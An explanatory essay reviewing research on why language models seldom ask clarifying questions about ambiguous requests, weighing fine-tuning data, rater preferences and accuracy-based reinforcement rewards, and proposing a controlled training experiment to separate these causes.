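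The new version also has a section about memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects.

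These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and both versions say that the models in use do not yet fully reflect the policy.

### Evenly matched readings

Even an ideal assistant would recognize ambiguity more often than it asked about it. Suppose it receives 100 ambiguous questions, 70 of which have one dominant reading. It would call all 100 ambiguous and ask about at most 30, so the gap between the two rates would be at least 70 percentage points even though every decision was reasonable. Calling a question ambiguous means only that a second plausible reading exists, whereas the decision to ask depends on how likely that reading is. A large gap therefore does not by itself show that a model is failing its users.

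The defense doesn't apply to silent answers when the readings are similarly likely. A user who asks about the Giants and gets the wrong team's roster has to notice the mistake and start again. When the readings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a silent answer has the lowest value in the table above, well below a question, a list or a stated assumption. OpenAI's policy also rules out a silent answer to the Giants question.

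How much of the measured gap the defense covers depends on how many questions in the main datasets have a dominant reading. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the labels don't record how likely each reading is. Researchers could estimate these probabilities by asking several dozen people per question what they would mean by it. Even a sample of 100 questions would be informative.

In the meantime, Su and Cardie's results allow a rough check. GPT-4.1 asked about only two of their 575 ambiguous questions. If 90% of the questions had a dominant reading, about 57 would not, and the model would have needed to list the readings or state an assumption for at least 55 of those to avoid silently choosing between close alternatives. Su and Cardie's judge counts such replies as "only answered", so GPT-4.1 may have done this for some of them, but someone would have to read its replies to find out.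 The deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested seldom stated an assumption, which suggests GPT-4.1 may not have either, though their task was very different. The prompt also apparently asked for a direct answer, so it would be reasonable for the model not to ask, even when the readings were evenly matched.

A better test of the defense would be whether models ask more often as the probability of the most likely reading falls. A model that weighed the downsides in roughly this way would rarely ask when one reading had a probability of 0.9, and would often ask, list the readings or state an assumption when none was above 0.5. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* comes closest to testing this. It found only a weak link between the models' uncertainty and their questions, so confidence in one reading can't fully explain why they didn't ask.

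## Whether the gap shows that training discourages questions

The popular explanation of the gap is an argument with four premises:

1. Models can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones.
2. By default, they seldom ask about either kind.
3. Asking would often serve users better than answering.
4. If a model has an ability and doesn't use it, the reason lies in what its training rewarded.

Su and Cardie argue that training teaches models to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it doesn't earn a high reward. But their experiment only compares finished models, so it can't show how any of them behaved earlier in training.

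The first three premises are partly true. GPT-4.1 labeled about three-quarters of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but it also gave that label to about half of the clear ones, and some weaker models flagged both kinds almost equally often. Models rarely ask for clarification of factual questions, though some newer agents do so quite often when they have a tool for it. When no reading is much more likely than the others, asking is usually better than answering without mentioning the ambiguity, though answering with a list or a stated assumption may be better still. The fourth premise, which connects the gap to training, is the least certain.

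### Abilities that models don't use

The fourth premise is false as a general rule. GPT-4.1 can write Latin, but it doesn't answer in Latin when someone asks in English who played Annie. Raters probably never marked down a Latin answer to such a question, because the model would hardly ever have produced one. It answers in English because English questions had English answers in nearly all the examples it learned from. Training explains this, as it explains everything a model does, but it didn't need a reward that discouraged Latin.

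A narrower claim worth testing is that, with a different reward, the same model would recognize ambiguity equally well and ask about it more often. This could be false if the model seldom asked even before its developers applied any reward. It could also be false if the model recognizes ambiguity only when a prompt mentions it, because the model would then not recognize the ambiguity while answering and could not act on it. Su and Cardie's judging prompt lists the signs of an ambiguous question, so their results are compatible with the second possibility.

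"Training" can also refer to three different causes, which should show up at different stages.

| Possible cause | Where it acts | What should happen to the rate of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Few clarifying questions to imitate | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | It is low before preference training starts |
| Raters who prefer complete answers | Preference training | It falls during preference training |
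| Rewards for matching a reference answer | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | It falls during reinforcement learning |

Developers could fix the first cause by adding examples, the second by changing how raters compare replies, and the third by changing the tasks or the grader.

### Few clarifying questions to imitate

CLAM provides some evidence that models seldom asked clarifying questions even before preference training. Kuhn and colleagues used davinci, which OpenAI had only pretrained, and text-davinci-002, which they say was also fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people. Both models rarely asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. If that description is right, neither had gone through preference training, so raters can't have taught them to stop asking.

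However, the prompt may have contributed. It introduced the text as a conversation with "a question-answering bot", and a pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. A person writing dialogue for a character described that way would probably make it answer questions too.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that the assistant asks a question in only 11.83% of samples in UltraChat, a popular fine-tuning dataset of synthetic conversations. That figure includes offers such as "Would you like more examples?", so the share with a clarifying question is presumably much smaller.

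A model can't learn to ask by imitating examples in which nobody asks. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that demonstrations without a behavior provide no signal for discovering it, and adds that comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning makes little sense unless one knows where the demonstrations came from. Fine-tuning on examples that include clarifying questions can teach a model to ask them. Zhang, Knox and Choi fine-tuned three pretrained models on a mixture of direct answers and clarifying questions. Judging by the average number of turns they report, before any preference training the models asked for clarification on about 12% (Llama 2 7B), 40% (Llama 3 8B) and 43% (Gemma 7B) of the test questions.

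Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer directly, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. They tested checkpoints from every training stage of Tülu 3, an openly published series that starts from the pretrained Llama 3.1 and then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and finally reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

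During supervised fine-tuning, the model became much less likely to abstain on questions whose context lacks a key detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data may contain few prompts of this kind. If they are right, much of the loss of abstention came from a stage that uses no reward. But a pretrained model often rambles instead of answering, and the judge may have counted some of that as abstention. In that case, part of the drop could reflect the model learning to answer questions.

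### Raters who see only one reply

The best-known version of the claim about raters comes from Zhang, Knox and Choi's 2024 paper, which presents it as speculation. When raters label a single turn, they may rate a complete answer above a clarifying question, even if the answer assumes too much. The paper's two-turn labels should correct this, because raters also see what follows the question.

Suppose three raters ask "Who played Annie?", and each has a different one of the three film versions in mind. One candidate reply names the 2014 actress. The other asks which version the user means, and after hearing the answer, the model gets two of the three actresses right. With two-turn labels, each candidate's score is the share of raters who end up with the answer they wanted:

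Direct answer: (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33

Clarifying question: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67

The question wins the vote, but it can lose with single-turn labels. The rater who meant the 2014 film will choose the direct answer. The other two see a plausible name next to a question that hasn't yet led to an answer. If just one of them doesn't notice that the name belongs to the wrong film, the direct answer wins by two votes to one.

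Under two-turn labels, a clarifying question scores no higher than a direct answer if the model can't use the user's reply. If the model knew only one of the three actresses, both responses would score 0.33, and the direct answer would win because the scheme breaks ties in its favor.

Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated users instead of collecting such labels from people. They simulated one user for each answer that a dataset lists, which makes all the answers equally common. For the first Harry Potter film, half of the simulated users would want the date of the London premiere, so a useful clarifying question would be preferred to an answer that gives only the general release date. Real raters would mostly want the general release date, so they might well prefer the direct answer.

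In the main experiment, each model wrote six candidate questions for each request and then trained on preferences among them. Models trained on two-turn labels gave answers with an F1 about 4 to 5 points higher than models trained on labels from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. A second experiment let the models choose between asking and answering. Two-turn labels improved their decisions about when to ask by 3% over existing methods, and Llama 2 went from asking a clarifying question for about 12% of requests to 56%.

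That increase had little to do with which questions people had labeled ambiguous. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer agreed with AmbigQA's labels 53.7% of the time, and asking at random at the same rate would have agreed 52.1% of the time. Llama 2 also scored higher on unambiguous questions when it always asked first (38.3 F1) than when it answered directly (25.4 F1), though these questions shouldn't have needed clarification. The simulated user knew the intended answer, so its replies may have contained useful hints.

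Even if training got a model to ask whenever it should, that wouldn't show why it had failed to ask before. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models with a reward of −2 for answering too early, −0.8 for a question that misses the point, and up to 1 for a question that covers all the missing information. These rewards give a model a strong incentive to ask, whatever the original cause.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used pretrained models because the instruction-tuned versions had already trained on the dataset behind their test questions. Their models had therefore not gone through ordinary preference training, and single-turn labels couldn't have made them reluctant to ask. Two-turn labels still made them ask more, so the increase is not evidence that single-turn labels discourage questions. The comparison with Starling doesn't test that conjecture either, because Starling only ranked clarifying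 questions against each other and never had to choose between a question and an answer.

### Do raters mark questions down?

The closest thing to a direct test is Shaikh and colleagues' count of questions in UltraFeedback, a dataset for preference training. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The dataset is too large for chance to explain the difference.

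These figures suggest a modest disadvantage for replies that contain questions. If the two replies in a pair contained questions independently of each other, a reply with a question would beat one without about 42% of the time. It would win somewhat less often if some prompts tend to lead to questions in both replies, which seems likely.

However, the count includes all kinds of questions and prompts. Some rejected replies may have lost because they were worse in other ways, and a reply that asks about an already clear request should lose. UltraFeedback's preferences also come from a language model rather than from people. A cleaner test would use only ambiguous requests, pair a well-chosen question with a good direct answer, and have people choose between them with and without seeing the next turn. It should also record which interpretation of the request each person had in mind, because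 a rater who gets the right answer immediately has good reason to prefer it.

If raters do mark questions down, models should ask less after preference training. Shaikh and colleagues tested this by having models write the supporter's next message at each point in 100 conversations where one person gives another emotional support. They distinguished clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant, from follow-up questions, which seek more detail about something already understood. The table shows how many messages mainly served each purpose, for versions of Llama 7B whose developers had used feedback datasets from real people.

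| Writer of the message | Follow-up question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 15.6% | 3.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 3.1% |

Two methods of preference training, DPO and PPO, each reduced follow-up questions by a fifth or more. But the rate of clarifying questions barely changed with DPO and rose slightly with PPO. It fell most during supervised fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with Mistral 7B, clarifying questions rose from 0.47% of messages to 0.93% after DPO. All these differences amount to only a few messages, so none is good evidence of a change in either direction.

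Shaikh and colleagues found that Mistral's choices about when to clarify matched the human supporters' choices less closely as DPO went on. This could mean that preference training made its questions less well timed, but there were so few clarifying questions that the measure is noisy.

*STaR-GATE* (2024), which trains models to ask about users' preferences, cites an earlier version of this work as evidence that preference training can make models worse at asking follow-up questions. The table supports this, but it gives much less support to the claim about ambiguity. The boundary between follow-up and clarifying questions is blurry, though. When someone wrote that they didn't trust people, and the supporter asked whether that meant family or people in general, Shaikh and colleagues classified the question as a follow-up, but many would call it a clarifying question.

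AbstentionBench also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on raters' preferences, because it suggests that preference training doesn't always discourage replies that withhold a direct answer. On most of its categories, Tülu 3 abstained more often after supervised fine-tuning and preference training than before them. The main exception was the category in which the context lacks a key detail. Kirichenko and colleagues don't list the separate category for requests with an unclear intent, the closest to ambiguous requests, as an exception.

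### Rewards for matching a reference answer

The mechanism is clearest for the third cause. A common method of reinforcement learning called GRPO samples a group of replies to the same request and compares the reward *r* of each with the group's average:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the grader's reference answer to the question about Annie is the actress from the 2014 version. Out of eight replies, three name her, four name someone else and one asks which version the user means. Then μ is 3/8 = 0.375 and σ is about 0.48.

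Naming the 2014 actress: (1 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ 1.3

Naming someone else: (0 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ −0.8

Asking: (0 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ −0.8

A reward of zero therefore discourages a question exactly as much as it discourages a wrong answer, even if the question was the most sensible of the eight replies. But this only happens if the model sometimes asks. If all eight replies are guesses, training affects questions only indirectly, by making some of the guesses more likely. Reinforcement learning could therefore remove a habit of asking, but it is a poor explanation for why a model that never had the habit doesn't ask.

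Song and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They trained four small models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30% of the unanswerable problems from UMWP before training, and to 8% after ordinary training, in which every problem has an answer. The other models showed similar declines.

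The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned full marks. The table compares the two runs. GSM8K is a set of ordinary grade-school problems.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable UMWP problems: ordinary run | With 10% unanswerable problems | GSM8K problems solved: ordinary run | With 10% unanswerable problems |
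|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

This is much better evidence about causes than a successful remedy alone, because the paper also shows that abstention decreased under the ordinary reward. Each pair of runs started from the same model and differed only in whether some of the problems were unanswerable. In the ordinary run, "I don't know" could never receive a reward. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, but when they made up 30% of its training problems, its refusal rate on the unanswerable test sets reached about 90%.

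The three larger models didn't learn to refuse everything in mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct still solved 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it can have refused at most 15% of them. Song and colleagues also report that it refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, which they take as a sign that the ability carries over to other subjects. But they didn't test it on answerable factual questions, so it may refuse nearly all of those too.

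The main limitation in explaining why models don't ask is that only "I don't know" counted as a refusal. A model that asked for the missing number would have received no reward in either run. So even the improved training, which taught the model to admit that it couldn't answer, would discourage clarifying questions.

### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the last stage of Tülu 3's training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, also reduced abstention. They then compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and abstained less even in mathematics and science, where such models are strongest.

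This second comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it might seem, because both reasoning models, s1.1 32B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning. An accuracy reward could have affected them only through the examples they copied. Longer reasoning may also reduce abstention by itself. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, without changing its training, it solved more problems but abstained no more often on one mathematics dataset and less often on another.

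*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, extends the comparison to six families of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered complete questions and how well they abstained on incomplete ones, which the researchers attribute to reasoning training. But the gap could be larger partly because the reasoning versions answered complete questions better, and developers often change the data as well as the reward when they make a reasoning version.

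They also found that models first mentioned missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, so the models did most of their reasoning after they could have stopped. This is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears, because the prompt had warned the models that information might be missing, and the judge model that looked for such remarks made mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one sentence in twenty, it would on average flag a "remark" by the twentieth sentence of any long reasoning.

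The paper's new reward encourages a model to stop once it has noticed the gap:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Accuracy is 1 if the model answers a complete question correctly or abstains on an incomplete one, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. Abstaining after sentence 12 would have raised the reward to about 0.92, and guessing after sentence 40 would have lowered it to 0.125.

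Training four models with this reward raised abstention by 14.7% on average, according to the paper's abstract, and made the reasoning 44% shorter. The main text gives an increase of 0.175 in the share of incomplete questions on which the models abstained. Accuracy on complete questions fell by only 0.03. A plain accuracy reward that gave credit for abstaining on incomplete questions also raised abstention but did little to shorten the reasoning. This agrees with Song and colleagues' result that models learn to withhold an answer when doing so can earn a reward.

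### Abstaining is not asking

Of the studies that compare models before and after some form of training, only those by Shaikh and colleagues and by Zhang, Knox and Choi counted clarifying questions separately. The studies by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues counted them as abstentions, along with statements of uncertainty and "I don't know", so their results would look the same if a model replaced all its questions with refusals.

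A model's scores for refusing and for clarifying can differ greatly, so measuring only refusals can miss a large change in clarification. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores the two separately on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 47.2 for refusing and only 2.3 for clarifying. With a few examples in the prompt, its refusal score barely changed, at 45.9, while its clarification score rose to 36.7.

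The strongest evidence about rewards concerns "I don't know" answers, and the evidence about questions is weaker and more mixed. An accuracy reward can reasonably be expected to suppress questions as it does refusals, since it gives no credit for either, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Several of the models Su and Cardie tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are not reasoning models in the usual sense, and they rarely asked questions either.

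### An experiment that could decide between the causes

A good test would start with one pretrained model and change one thing at a time. Olmo 3 would suit this test because the data and code for each of its training stages are public.

To test the first cause, a shortage of examples of asking, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the model on the same requests. The first copy would train on demonstrations in which the assistant always answers, and the second on demonstrations in which it asks about some of the ambiguous requests. If the first copy hardly ever asks and the second often does, the shortage is enough to explain why a model doesn't ask.

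The remaining tests should start from the second copy, because a reward can't suppress questions that the model never asks. Each test would compare two runs that differ only in how they reward asking. For preference training, the same people would label the same pairs of replies for both runs, with single-turn labels for one and two-turn labels for the other. For reinforcement learning, both runs would use the same tasks, and a simulated user would answer any question. One run would score the final answer as usual, minus a small penalty for each question, while the other would give zero to any attempt that contained a question.

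The penalty for asking a question has to be set carefully. Without one, a model could learn to ask every time, and asking less often isn't always worse. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model overused clarifying questions and lists of answers on AmbigQA when it was only prompted. After training with explicit penalties, it answered directly more often and asked for clarification mainly when the question was ambiguous.

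After every stage, the researchers would measure recognition and asking on the same questions, testing each question several times. Half the questions would be ambiguous and half clear, with similar lengths. To measure recognition, they would ask the model whether each question is ambiguous and, in a separate prompt, whether it is clear, so that a preference for answering "yes" or "no" doesn't distort the result. To measure asking, they would give the model the question without mentioning clarification. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) measures asking this way with a simulated shopping assistant. The prompt contains the assistant's role, a list of products and an instruction to reply to the user, but doesn't mention that the assistant may ask a question.

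The most informative figure would be how often the model asks about the questions it judges ambiguous. Suppose that after fine-tuning it judges 60 of 100 ambiguous questions to be ambiguous and asks about 18 of those 60, or 30%. If it still judged 60 ambiguous after the run in which asking earns no reward, but asked about only 2 of them, and the other run left both numbers about the same, that would be strong evidence for the reward explanation.

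| Recognition | Asking | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same in both runs | Falls only when questions earn nothing | The reward discourages questions about ambiguity the model recognizes |
| Falls when questions earn nothing | Falls in the same run | Training also weakens recognition |
| The same in both runs | Falls equally in both | Something other than the reward for asking, such as longer reasoning |
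| The same in both runs | Rises equally for ambiguous and clear questions when questions can earn a reward | The reward changes how willing the model is to ask, but not how well it chooses when to |

Recognition here is measured by d′, which accounts for false alarms as well as hits. The judge should also label stated assumptions and lists of possible interpretations separately, because a model that stops asking but starts stating its assumptions hasn't learned to hide the ambiguity.

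The experiment wouldn't be especially expensive. Song and colleagues needed about 150 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, for each run with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a dozen such runs would take about 1,800 hours. The results wouldn't settle why GPT-4.1 or Claude rarely asked, since those models are larger and their developers haven't published the details of their training. But OpenAI and Anthropic could give the same two prompts to any checkpoints they saved between training stages. Although this wouldn't compare matched runs, it would show whether the models ever asked more often and, if so, when they stopped.
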